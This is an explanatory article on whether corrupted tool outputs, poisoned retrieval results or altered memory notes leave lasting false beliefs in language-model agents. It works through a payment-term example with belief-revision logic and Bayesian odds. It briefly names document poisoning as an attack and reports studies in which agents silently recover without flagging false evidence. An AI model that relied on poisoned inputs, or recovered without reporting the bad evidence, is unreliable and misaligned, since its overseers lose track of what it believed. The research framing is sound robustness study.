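# Do corrupted retrieval results or tool outputs permanently damage a language-model agent's beliefs?

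## What is an agent's belief state, and what would count as permanent damage?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, in a loop. The model calls tools such as a search engine or a database, reads the results, and decides what to do next. Companies use agents for tasks such as writing software and processing paperwork, and that work can suffer when an agent reads something false. A database can return the wrong row, or an attacker can plant a document for the agent to find, which security researchers call poisoning. In both cases the agent has read a corrupted input and may act on it. We also need to know how much of the error remains after the agent receives correct information.

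An agent's belief here means a claim that the agent treats as true in its answers and actions. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training sets before anyone uses it. It takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. It can't look anything up by itself, so the program does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This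 repeats until the model writes its final message. A single user request can take hundreds of calls.

Retrieval works the same way for the model. A search over a collection of documents returns passages, which are added to the prompt as text.

Codex sends the whole history again with every query, and each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The server keeps no record of the conversation between queries, so the model has access to earlier steps only because Codex resends them. A false result from the third call is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless something removes it. A correction is added further down in the prompt and leaves the false result in place.

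### Where a belief can sit

An agent's belief state consists of the model's weights, its context and, in many agents, a memory store. The context is the text that the model can read at one step. The memory store holds records outside the model that the agent writes and later reads back, often in another session. These parts differ a great deal in how long they last and in what can change them.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, give a formula for the output of an agent at step $t$. In simplified notation it reads

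$$\text{output}_t \sim f_\theta\big(x_t,\ R(M_t, q_t)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent has just observed, together with any other state it carries. $M_t$ is the memory store, from which $R$ fetches the records that match a query $q_t$. The model $f$, with weights $\theta$, receives $x_t$ and the fetched records, often joined into one text. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its output from the possible continuations. The subscript $t$ marks quantities that change from step to step, and $\theta$ has no subscript because the weights stay fixed.

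Reading a false document does not change the model's weights, so a new session with an empty context and no notes starts from exactly the same model as before. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares the memory store to a diary. A lesson in a diary helps only a person who opens it at the right page, while a lesson the person has absorbed is available everywhere. Likewise, a false lesson in the store can mislead the agent only when it is retrieved. Errors might still reach the weights indirectly, because some providers retrain their models on user interactions. Cursor, for example, describes a cycle of about five hours that turns these interactions into reward signals and adjusts all the weights of its coding model, Composer. But this would take a training run over billions of tokens, not just an agent reading a page.

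The context, by contrast, grows with every call, and the program has to remove material to keep it within its size limit. Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes two ways to do this. Compaction replaces the whole conversation with a summary, which loses detail by design. Tool-result clearing replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder, by default keeping only the three most recent, and leaves everything else in place, including what the model wrote about those outputs. A corrupted document can therefore disappear from the context while the agent's own sentence repeating its content stays.

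Compaction can alter an agent's beliefs even when no input was false. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of coding agents, describes a run in which an agent recovered only part of its earlier work and concluded that something it had checked had "never actually been verified". In another run, the agent attributed a detail to its summary that the summary did not contain. Two runs can't establish how often this happens, but they show that some wrong beliefs in long tasks don't come from corrupted inputs.

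A note in the memory store, which the agent can create, edit or delete through tool calls, is more durable. It remains after every compaction and after the session ends, unless the agent changes or deletes it or the developer stops keeping it.

An agent may hold copies of one belief in several of these places. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says that an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and model parameters. It points out that this makes it harder to apply the classical theory of belief revision, which prescribes how a set of beliefs should absorb a new claim.

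The outside world is not part of an agent's belief state, but the agent changes it by editing files, sending messages and moving money. These changes can remain after the belief that led to them is gone, and the agent may later mistake them for new evidence.

### One error, followed through

Suppose an agent schedules a company's invoice payments. It receives an invoice dated 1 March and searches the company's files for the supplier's payment term, which is the number of days the company has to pay. The top result is a corrupted summary of supplier terms that gives 60 days. The contract gives 30 days, but the agent reads it only later, while checking something else.

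By then the error has spread. The context contains the summary and the agent's conclusions from it, that payment is due on 30 April and the March cash forecast therefore needs no entry for this supplier. The memory store contains a note giving the supplier's term as 60 days. The company's payment system now has an order for 30 April, thirty days after the true due date of 31 March. The model's weights have not changed, and they may hold a general expectation about typical payment terms but nothing about this contract.

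Now the agent reads the contract. Its context contains both 30 and 60, and the model has to decide which source to trust. Suppose it chooses 30. The note in the memory store still gives 60 until the agent edits it, so an agent that forgets the note may get the next invoice wrong even if it pays this one on time. The forecast is also still wrong, and this error is harder to find because the forecast doesn't contain the number 60. To see that the forecast needs redoing, the agent needs provenance, a record of where a claim came from and what the agent inferred from it. The payment order also stands until someone cancels it, so an agent that corrects its beliefs but forgets the order will pay late.

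### Recovery, residue and permanent damage

Several quite different outcomes are possible after the agent has read the contract, and the word "recovered" covers too many of them.

| Term | Meaning | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The false claim continues from one update to the next | The agent reads the contract and its next summary still gives 60 days |
| Recurrence | The false claim comes back after a correct one | The agent answers "30 days", then reads its old note a week later and uses 60 |
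| Omission | The false claim vanishes and no correct one replaces it | The summary no longer mentions a payment term |
| Recovery | The agent returns to the beliefs or performance it would have had without the corruption | Term, due date, forecast and note all match those of an agent that read only the contract |
| Silent recovery | The agent reaches the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong | The agent reports 30 days and never mentions the faulty summary |
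| Residue | A lasting difference remains although the headline belief is right | The agent reports 30 days, but the March forecast still has no entry |
| Permanent damage | No amount of ordinary clean evidence removes the error | The agent reads the contract, then the supplier's reminders, and goes on using 60 |

The distinction between persistence, recurrence and omission comes from *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which followed an agent through a text-based simulation. The agent's memory was a short summary that the model rewrote at every step, using the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. At one point the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance, but the new observation reported a kitchen and an empty pot. The next summary corrected the location but not the claim about the pot. That claim survived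 several more observations of an empty pot, became vague, and then disappeared without the agent ever correcting it. The location became wrong again, although the agent was still in the kitchen. Choi and colleagues picked this one trajectory after the fact, so it doesn't show how common these errors are. It does show that a single update can correct one claim and leave another wrong despite contrary evidence, so recovery has to be judged claim by claim.

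When an agent drops a false figure without replacing it, it is easy to mistake the omission for recovery. An accounts agent that no longer has the payment term will search for it again, and the corrupted summary may still be the top result.

Agents often seem to recover from a false tool output without saying that it was false. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful agent runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts to answer, replaced one tool output on which the answer depended, and let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of judged runs. In 54.8% they did so without explicitly acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The missing acknowledgment makes no difference to the supplier waiting for its money, but it might matter for the agent's beliefs. Someone reading the log can't tell whether the agent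 rejected the false summary or merely happened to rely on the contract, and a document that the agent never marked as false can mislead it again.

Permanent damage is the strongest of these terms, and a result that looks like it may be something weaker. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered entries in an agent's memory store by hand during runs that had otherwise succeeded. If they altered a fact several steps after the agent had established it, the agent often noticed, since the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. If the agent had written the fact before a reset that cleared the conversation, it never recovered. The paper calls this corruption undetectable in principle. That is correct if the agent can only reason, because it can't notice a conflict with evidence it no longer has. But an accounts agent could still reopen the contract and see the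 conflict. An error that lasts because the agent never sees the correct information again is a serious practical problem, but it counts as permanent damage only if it would persist after the agent saw that information.

"Ordinary" clean evidence means the documents and tool results that an agent encounters while working. Without the word "ordinary", no damage would count as permanent, because an engineer can always wipe the memory store and start over.

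### The gap to measure

All of this comes down to a comparison with a never-corrupted control, meaning the same agent on the same task with only correct inputs. Let $S$ be some score, such as the share of questions about the supplier that the agent answers correctly, and let $n$ count the pieces of clean evidence that have reached the agent since the corruption. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta(n) = S_{\text{control}}(n) - S_{\text{corrupted}}(n)$$

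If the agent recovers, the gap $\Delta$ falls to zero. If $\Delta$ reaches zero for the payment term but stays above zero for the forecast, that is residue. If the damage is permanent, $\Delta$ stays above zero however large $n$ becomes. No finite experiment can quite establish this, because it can show only that the gap had not closed by the time the researchers stopped.

The control has to run more than once, because an agent's behavior varies randomly between runs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models on 24 multi-step tasks and compared the final state of the environment with that of a clean run. The two matched in 60.4% of trials after a tool had silently returned a wrong value, while two clean runs matched in 63.3%. The difference is within ordinary run-to-run variation. The wrong values could still have done harm, because,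 as Kraishan notes, a wrong value that an agent reads changes what it reports rather than what it does to the environment. For example, an accounts agent that wrongly tells a manager "60 days" but schedules nothing has misinformed the manager without changing the payment system.

The clean evidence also has to reach the agent, and a large performance gap can arise simply because it did not. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical work histories up to a chosen point in an e-commerce task. The tool then returned a correct value, a wrong value with no sign of error, or an explicit failure. Retention, the success rate after a silently wrong value divided by the success rate after a correct one, ranged from 0.345 to 0.526 across the models. Agents could get the correct value at any time by calling the tool again, but in runs where the agent had not noticed the problem,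 the latest output it held from that tool was correct only 0.3% of the time. Most of this gap is therefore weak evidence about whether clean evidence works, because the agents almost never fetched it.

Task scores can miss a false belief. Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong value would change the business outcome at 146 of their 167 test points (87.4%). At the rest it made no difference. For example, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both clear a 60-second threshold. Likewise, a company that pays every invoice on the day it arrives would never discover that its agent has the payment term wrong.

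Asking the agent helps, but its answers are also an imperfect guide to what it believes. Kraishan judged whether agents had noticed a fault from what they wrote, so an agent that noticed but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. The contents of the memory store are not conclusive either. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides behaviour, and the two can differ. The note giving 60 days may go unread for months. Or, if a test only asks about the payment term, the agent may answer "30 days" and be recorded as fully recovered, then retrieve the note when the next invoice comes in and schedule the payment for day 60.

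## What do formal theories of belief revision predict after a false input?

In the payment case, the agent reads a false summary and later reads the contract that contradicts it. Logicians have studied sequences like this since the 1980s under the name belief revision. Their theories describe an ideal reasoner rather than a language model, but they show what an agent would have to do and remember to recover from the false summary.

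The prediction depends on the revision operator, the rule that updates a belief state given a new claim. Under conditioning, a single false input can permanently rule out the truth. Minimal revision often restores the agent's main belief but can leave other effects of the error in its belief state. Lexicographic revision returns the agent to exactly the state it would have had without the error, if someone eventually corrects it.

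### The AGM theory

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in *On the logic of theory change*, set out the standard theory in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. They represent an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that already contains everything that follows logically from it. This is an idealisation, since no real agent has drawn every consequence of what it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three operations on $K$:

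- Expansion, $K + p$, adds the claim $p$ and all its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ and adds nothing.
- Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept that the term is 30 days, the agent first gives up the belief that it isn't, and then adds the new claim.

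Contraction is the difficult step because the agent usually has to choose which beliefs to give up. Suppose it believes that an invoice is dated 1 March, that the term is 30 days, and therefore that payment is due on 31 March. To stop believing in the due date, it has to give up the invoice date or the term, and logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM uses a selection function to pick the best of the largest subsets of $K$ that don't imply $p$. The agent then keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen subsets share. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives little guidance on where such preferences should come from.

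The success postulate requires that $p$ is in $K * p$, so the agent believes whatever input it receives. An AGM agent therefore accepts the false summary, but it also accepts the contract, so its belief about the payment term recovers in a single step. The theory guarantees much less about the agent's other beliefs, since its postulates cover one revision at a time. They leave open which beliefs the agent gives up along with the old payment term and which of those it regains.

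Some logicians drop the success postulate and let the agent refuse an input. In David Makinson's screened revision, for example, the agent rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. This would keep out many false inputs. But if a false claim belongs to the core, the agent will also reject every correction, so the damage is permanent.

### Belief bases and the recovery postulate

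AGM treats "the term is 60 days" and "payment is due on 30 April" as beliefs of equal standing, even if the agent inferred the due date from the term. A belief base instead contains only the claims that the agent holds independently. All other claims count as derived, and a derived claim is removed automatically if it loses its support.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with two people, Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs separately. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, while Bob now expects her not to. So two agents with identical beliefs can disagree after the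 same correction. Likewise, if an accounts agent has saved the payment term and the due date as unconnected notes, correcting the term will leave the due date wrong. Truth maintenance systems, programs from the late 1970s that stored the reasons for each belief, tackled the same problem before AGM.

AGM's recovery postulate has a misleading name for our purposes. It reads

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

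and it concerns an agent that removes a belief and then puts the same belief back. Everything that the agent lost in the removal has to return. This has nothing to do with recovering from an error, and it can even work against it.

Suppose I read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. I then learn that the book is a historical novel, so I stop believing that she had a child at all. Later, a reliable source tells me that she did have a child. The recovery postulate then requires me to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although only the novel ever supported this. A logically closed set that contains "she had a son" also contains "if she had a child, she had a son". Removing "she had a child" doesn't require removing that conditional, so when I learn that she had a child, the conditional implies that she had a son.

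A belief base never contained the conditional, because nobody held it as an independent belief. Once the novel's claims are removed, learning that Cleopatra had a child restores only the belief that she had a child. Contraction on belief bases therefore violates the recovery postulate, and this violation is an advantage for an agent with corrupted inputs.

### Repeated revision

A payment agent revises its beliefs many times, and a set of beliefs holds too little information for repeated revision. Two agents may hold the same beliefs and still differ in what they would believe next if they turned out to be wrong. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that AGM is too weak for sequences of observations and added four postulates.

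The usual way to represent the extra information is with an order over possible worlds. A world is a description of how things might be that answers every question the agent considers, and $s \prec t$ means that the agent finds world $s$ more plausible than world $t$. The agent believes whatever is true in all of its most plausible worlds. The rest of the order determines what it will believe if it learns that none of those worlds is the actual one.

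In the table, $\alpha$ is an earlier input and $\beta$ is the input directly after it. An $\alpha$-world is a world in which $\alpha$ is true. The conditions on the order describe what happens when the agent revises by $\alpha$.

| Postulate | Condition on beliefs | Condition on the order |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If $\beta$ implies $\alpha$, the agent ends with the beliefs that $\beta$ alone would have given it | The order among $\alpha$-worlds stays the same |
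| C2 | If $\beta$ contradicts $\alpha$, the agent ends with the beliefs that $\beta$ alone would have given it | The order among $\neg\alpha$-worlds stays the same |
| C3 | If $\beta$ alone would make the agent believe $\alpha$, it believes $\alpha$ after both inputs | An $\alpha$-world that was ahead of a $\neg\alpha$-world stays ahead |
| C4 | If $\beta$ alone would leave $\alpha$ possible, $\alpha$ is still possible after both inputs | An $\alpha$-world that was at least level with a $\neg\alpha$-world stays at least level |

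C2 matters most for corrupted inputs. It means that directly contradicted evidence has no effect on the resulting beliefs. If the agent reads that the term isn't 30 days and immediately afterwards reads that it is, it ends up believing exactly what it would have believed after reading only the second document. This follows from the condition on the order, because the false input doesn't change the order among worlds in which it is false, and those include every world that fits the correction.

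This strong guarantee applies only if the correction comes immediately after the error. It covers the agent's beliefs but not the whole order, so the false input may still influence what the agent falls back on later.

C2 can also remove too much. Suppose an agent with no view about a contract reads a single sentence stating that the term isn't 30 days and that the contract covers exports. It then learns that the term is 30 days. Under C2, it must also give up its belief about exports, because it wouldn't have formed that belief from the correction alone. That seems right if the whole document was forged, but wrong if the author only mistyped a number. C2 gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't depend on where a claim came from.

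### Three operators and one example

Let $p$ be "the term is 30 days" and $q$ be "the contract covers exports". Then there are four worlds, which I write as $pq$, $p\neg q$, $\neg pq$ and $\neg p\neg q$. For example, $\neg pq$ is the world in which the term isn't 30 days and the contract does cover exports. Both claims are in fact true, and the agent starts with the right belief:

$$pq \prec p\neg q \prec \neg pq \prec \neg p\neg q$$

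Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, compare three operators. When an input arrives, each of them changes the order in its own way:

- Conditioning deletes every world in which the input is false.
- Minimal revision moves only the most plausible worlds in which the input is true to the front, and leaves the rest of the order as it was.
- Lexicographic revision moves all worlds in which the input is true ahead of all the others, and keeps the old order within each of the two groups.

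The agent now receives the false input $\neg p$, then the true inputs $q$ and $p$. The last row shows the uncorrupted control, which receives only $q$ and $p$.

| Input | Conditioning | Minimal revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\neg p$ (false) | $\neg pq \prec \neg p\neg q$ | $\neg pq \prec pq \prec p\neg q \prec \neg p\neg q$ | $\neg pq \prec \neg p\neg q \prec pq \prec p\neg q$ |
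| $q$ | $\neg pq$ | no change | $\neg pq \prec pq \prec \neg p\neg q \prec p\neg q$ |
| $p$ | no world left | $pq \prec \neg pq \prec p\neg q \prec \neg p\neg q$ | $pq \prec p\neg q \prec \neg pq \prec \neg p\neg q$ |
| Control | $pq$ | $pq \prec p\neg q \prec \neg pq \prec \neg p\neg q$ | $pq \prec p\neg q \prec \neg pq \prec \neg p\neg q$ |

Under conditioning, the false input alone causes permanent damage because it deletes the true world, and no later input can restore it. The correction makes things worse by deleting the last remaining world. Conditioning is a sensible rule for an agent whose inputs are always true, since true inputs never delete the true world.

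Minimal revision does much better, because the agent again believes that the term is 30 days and that the contract covers exports. However, unlike the control, it now ranks $\neg pq$ ahead of $p\neg q$. Suppose a further false message states that contracts covering exports never have 30-day terms, which rules out $pq$. The control moves to $p\neg q$, so it keeps the correct payment term but no longer believes that the contract covers exports. The corrupted agent moves to $\neg pq$ and gives up the correct payment term. The first error has made it easier for a later one to mislead the agent about the payment term.

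This residue is hard to detect. If the next input is $p$ or $q$, both agents keep their current beliefs. If it is $\neg p$ or $\neg q$, both end up with the same beliefs and the same order. A researcher who gives the agents one fact at a time will therefore never see a difference between them, because only an input that connects the two facts can reveal it.

Lexicographic revision leaves no residue here. The final order matches the control's in every position.

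### What the gentler operator loses

Minimal revision can also lose true information that arrives while the agent is in error. Booth and Meyer retell an example of this in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2006). It comes from Darwiche and Pearl, who criticised minimal revision for this reason. We see a strange animal and take it for a bird. As it comes closer, we see that it is red. An expert then examines it and tells us that it isn't a bird. Under minimal revision we must stop believing that it is red, although nobody has questioned its colour.

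The same thing can happen to the payment agent. Suppose it initially believes $p$ but has no view on exports, so that $pq$ and $p\neg q$ are tied as most plausible and the other two worlds are tied below them. It receives the same three inputs, $\neg p$, $q$ and $p$. When $q$ arrives, the agent believes the false payment term, so minimal revision promotes only $\neg pq$. When $p$ arrives, minimal revision promotes $pq$ and $p\neg q$, which are still tied. The agent again believes the right payment term but has lost its belief about exports. The control keeps that belief because it read $q$ while it had the right term. Lexicographic revision avoids the loss because it promotes every world in which $q$ is true, including those the agent currently rejects.

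However, lexicographic revision always favours newer information over older, even when the older information was better. In Booth and Meyer's example, an agent sees a creature that is clearly red but too far away to identify. A local tells the agent that if the creature is red, it is a bird. The creature then comes closer and is plainly not a bird. A lexicographic agent concludes that the creature isn't red, so it rejects its own observation and keeps the local's rule. A false general rule can therefore do a lot of harm to such an agent if nobody directly contradicts it.

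Booth and Meyer propose restrained revision as a compromise. It moves the most plausible worlds that fit the input to the front, as minimal revision does, and otherwise uses the input only to break ties. This is enough to keep $q$ in the example with no view on exports. When the order has no ties, restrained and minimal revision are identical.

### When every error gets corrected

The four-world example shows lexicographic revision recovering once. Baltag and colleagues prove that it does so in general, under a condition that they call fairness. Suppose that for every claim the agent can observe, it could also observe the negation. A stream of inputs is fair if it meets three requirements:

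- every true observation appears at some point;
- only finitely many inputs are false;
- the negation of each false input appears later in the stream.

A revision operator is universal if, for every learnable set of worlds, there is some starting order from which the agent eventually settles on the true world, whichever world that is. On fair streams, lexicographic revision is universal (Proposition 13), but conditioning and minimal revision are not (Proposition 12).

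The central step of the proof for lexicographic revision is that a later correction cancels an error completely. Revising by a false claim $e$, then by any sequence of other inputs, and then by $\neg e$ gives the same order of worlds as leaving out $e$ altogether. Baltag and colleagues show this by algebra, but it also follows from how the agent ranks any two worlds. The agent ranks them by the latest input that is true in one and false in the other, placing the world where that input is true higher. If there is no such input, the two worlds keep their starting order. Since $e$ and $\neg e$ distinguish exactly the same pairs of worlds and $\neg e$ comes later, $e$ is never the latest input to distinguish a pair, so it has no effect on the final order.

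We can therefore cross out each error in a fair stream once its correction has arrived, which leaves a stream of true inputs. Baltag and colleagues show that lexicographic revision succeeds on such streams. With a suitable starting order, only finitely many worlds rank ahead of the true one, and each eventually moves behind it when a true observation distinguishes the two.

This is the best possible result for the gap $\Delta(n)$ between the corrupted agent and its control, because the gap becomes exactly zero on every question as soon as the last correction arrives. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and the agent can't tell when it has received the last correction.

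### Minimal revision with and without errors

The 2019 paper is less clear about how badly minimal revision does. According to its Proposition 11, minimal revision isn't universal even when all inputs are true and every observation has an observable negation. The printed counterexample has four worlds, $s_1$ to $s_4$, and three observations. One is true in $s_2$ and $s_4$, another in $s_3$ and $s_4$, and the last in all four. The negation of the first observation would be true in $s_1$ and $s_3$, but it isn't one of the three, so the example doesn't meet the proposition's conditions.

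No other four-world example would have worked either. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues prove in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) that minimal revision is universal for true inputs whenever the set of worlds is finite and every observation has an observable negation. In such a set, each world has a finite list of observations that are all true together only in that world. If the agent starts with all worlds tied, the true world always stays among the most plausible, and it becomes the single most plausible world once every observation on its list has arrived. Baccini and colleagues accept the general negative result, for which they cite Gierasimczuk's 2010 doctoral thesis. The two results are compatible, but any counterexample must have infinitely many worlds.

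This also affects Proposition 12, because its argument about minimal revision relies on Proposition 11. Baccini and colleagues give a direct argument that needs only four worlds. In the payment example, suppose the term is 30 days but the contract doesn't cover exports, so the true world is $p\neg q$. All four worlds start out tied. The inputs are $q$ (false), $\neg p$ (false), $p$ (true), and then $\neg q$ (true) repeated forever.

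1. After $q$, the worlds $pq$ and $\neg pq$ lead.
2. After $\neg p$, $\neg pq$ leads alone.
3. After $p$, $pq$ leads alone, so the agent has the right payment term again.
4. After $\neg q$, the worlds $p\neg q$ and $\neg p\neg q$ are tied in front, and more repetitions of $\neg q$ change nothing.

The agent ends up with no opinion on the payment term, even though it read the correct term after the false one, because the second correction undid the first. The stream is fair, since both errors received a correction, but the agent never settles on the truth. Reading $p$ once more would fix this.

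Repetition doesn't always help, however. Go back to the original example, in which $pq$ is true and the agent starts with the order $pq \prec p\neg q \prec \neg pq \prec \neg p\neg q$. Give it two false inputs, $\neg p$ and then $\neg q$. Minimal revision produces

$$p\neg q \prec \neg pq \prec pq \prec \neg p\neg q$$

Suppose the agent now receives only true inputs, alternating between $q$ and $p$ forever. When it reads $q$, it moves $\neg pq$ to the front and believes that the contract covers exports but the term isn't 30 days. When it reads $p$, it moves $p\neg q$ to the front and believes that the term is 30 days but the contract doesn't cover exports. The agent keeps switching between these two errors, and the true world never rises above third place.

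The agent began with the right beliefs, received two false inputs, and then received unlimited clean evidence, which never corrected its beliefs. Restrained revision gets caught in the same loop because this order has no ties. Lexicographic revision recovers as soon as it has read $q$ and $p$ once each. The other two operators would recover after a single input stating both facts, since only $pq$ fits it. The damage is therefore permanent only as long as the evidence arrives one fact at a time. For an agent that revises in this way, one contract that states both the term and its scope would help more than any number of documents that mention only one of them.

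Failures like this depend on the starting order and the sequence of inputs, and minimal revision usually does better than this. In *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) simulated the three operators on random sets of about five worlds, with 200 tests in each series and only true inputs. Minimal revision found the true world in 77% to 82% of tests, conditioning in 94% to 98%, and lexicographic revision in 97% to 99%. Some of the random sets were impossible to learn with any method, so even the universal operators sometimes failed. Conditioning would not score as well with false inputs, because one is enough to delete the true world.

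### What the theorems assume

Fairness requires a correction for every error, and agents often don't get one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that hadn't noticed a problem almost never obtained the correct value. Without that correction, lexicographic revision keeps the false belief, as any other operator would.

The correction also has to be the exact negation of the error, which documents rarely provide. Suppose the agent considers terms of 30, 45 and 60 days, from most to least plausible. The corrupted summary gives 60 and the contract then gives 30. Under lexicographic revision the order becomes $30 \prec 60 \prec 45$, whereas the control has $30 \prec 45 \prec 60$. The agent believes the right term, as C2 requires. But if it later learns that the 30-day clause has expired, it will fall back on the summary's 60 days, while the control will fall back on 45. This happens because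 the contract contradicted the summary without showing whether 60 days is more plausible than 45. To remove the residue, the agent would have to read that the term is not 60 days. A fair stream eventually includes that statement, but a contract is unlikely to mention someone else's incorrect figure.

The theorems also represent inputs as $p$ and $\neg p$, so the agent can't overlook a contradiction. A real agent reads "net 60" in one document and "payable within thirty days of invoice" in another, and has to work out that both refer to the same supplier and period. If it decides that the documents concern different subsidiaries, it will believe both, and the correction will have no effect.

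The agent might also notice the conflict but explain it wrongly. Logicians distinguish revision, in which the agent learns more about an unchanged world, from update, in which the world has changed. An agent that concludes from the contract that the payment term has changed will pay the next invoice on time. But it will still believe that the term used to be 60 days, so it will have no reason to recheck last month's payment. C2 does not prevent this error. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the counterpart of C2 for update contradicts the standard update postulates.

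An agent may also need to receive a correction more than once. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk model stubbornness as the number of times contrary evidence must arrive before the agent reacts to it. If that number is two and each correct document arrives only once, the agent never revises. A stubborn lexicographic agent can therefore fail where an ordinary one would succeed, although repeating every true input indefinitely overcomes this.

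Finally, the agent has to keep its whole order over worlds, including the worlds it currently rejects. Twenty yes-or-no claims already produce more than a million worlds. Almeida and Casals note that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. Even a complete order may not be enough. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, 2019) shows that the four postulates allow ways of revising that no order over worlds can represent.

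Under lexicographic revision, the starting ranking and the ordered list of all inputs determine every later ranking, so an agent could keep these and compute the current ranking when needed instead of storing each updated ranking. A language-model agent's context is such a list until the program compacts it. A summary that keeps only "the term is not 30 days" preserves the agent's current belief but discards the earlier inputs. When the contract arrives, the agent can still correct the payment term, but it can no longer reconstruct what else it would have believed without the error.

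## How much clean evidence does a probabilistic reasoner need to undo a false report?

A probabilistic reasoner believes a claim to some degree, whereas the agents in the last section either believed it or did not. We can therefore count how many corrections it takes to undo an error. We can't derive that count from the last section's results, because the two theories don't translate into each other. Kelly and Lin proved in 2012 that, under plausible assumptions, no AGM policy always produces the same all-or-nothing beliefs as Bayesian updating (recounted in Mierzewski, 2025, *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*).

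In the simplest case, one clean report cancels one equally reliable false report. Recovery takes longer, or fails, if the agent gives the false report more weight than it deserves.

### Counting in odds

Suppose the agent considers only two payment terms, the false 60 days and the true 30. The odds for the error are the probability of 60 divided by the probability of 30. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a report:

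$$\frac{P(60 \mid \text{report})}{P(30 \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(60)}{P(30)} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid 60)}{P(\text{report} \mid 30)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. A source that is right nine times in ten reports 60 days with probability 0.9 if the term is 60 and 0.1 if it is 30, so a report of 60 has a ratio of 9 and a report of 30 has a ratio of 1/9.

The agent starts at even odds and reads the false summary, while the never-corrupted control doesn't. Both then read independent clean reports.

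| Clean reports | Corrupted agent's odds for 60 | Control's odds for 60 | Gap in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9:1 | 1:1 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 1:1 | 1:9 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 1:9 | 1:81 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 1:81 | 1:729 | 0.011 |

The corrupted agent stays one report behind the control. The gap in probability soon becomes negligible but never reaches zero, whereas under lexicographic revision it does. More generally, if the false report has ratio $\Lambda$ and each clean report has ratio $1/\lambda$, the agent needs $\ln \Lambda / \ln \lambda$ clean reports to return to even odds. It needs more when each clean report is weak. If each clean source is right only six times in ten, $\lambda$ is 1.5 and the agent needs six reports before it favours the truth.

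If 45 days is also possible, the false summary leaves the reasoner favouring 60 over 45, as under lexicographic revision, and no number of clean reports removes that preference. If a source that errs is equally likely to report either wrong term, a report of 60 multiplies the odds of 60 against 45 by 18. Each later report of 30 is equally unlikely under both, so it leaves those odds unchanged.

### Reports that resist correction

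If the agent treats the false report as certain, it gives the true value, 30 days, a probability of zero. Multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero, so no later report can correct the belief. Conditioning on plausibility orders produced the same permanent damage.

Language models can treat a reported figure as certain. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models a coin's probability of heads and then showed them sixteen new tosses. Some prompts instructed the model to assume the figure, while others attributed it to a source with a stated record of accuracy. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, no model revised a figure it had been instructed to assume, which is arguably just obedience. But Llama-3.1-8B also left the fallible source's figure unchanged. It revised that figure when asked only about the next toss, so whether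 it treated the claim as certain depended on the question.

A more common problem is counting copies as independent reports. If a search returns five copies of the false summary and the agent treats them as independent, the odds for 60 become $9^5$ to 1, or 59,049:1, and the agent needs five independent clean reports to return to even odds. Each extra copy should have a likelihood ratio of 1, because it repeats the original whatever the true term is, so the odds should have stayed at 9:1. Corrections should be counted the same way, so three reminders generated by the supplier's software from one database record count as one clean report.

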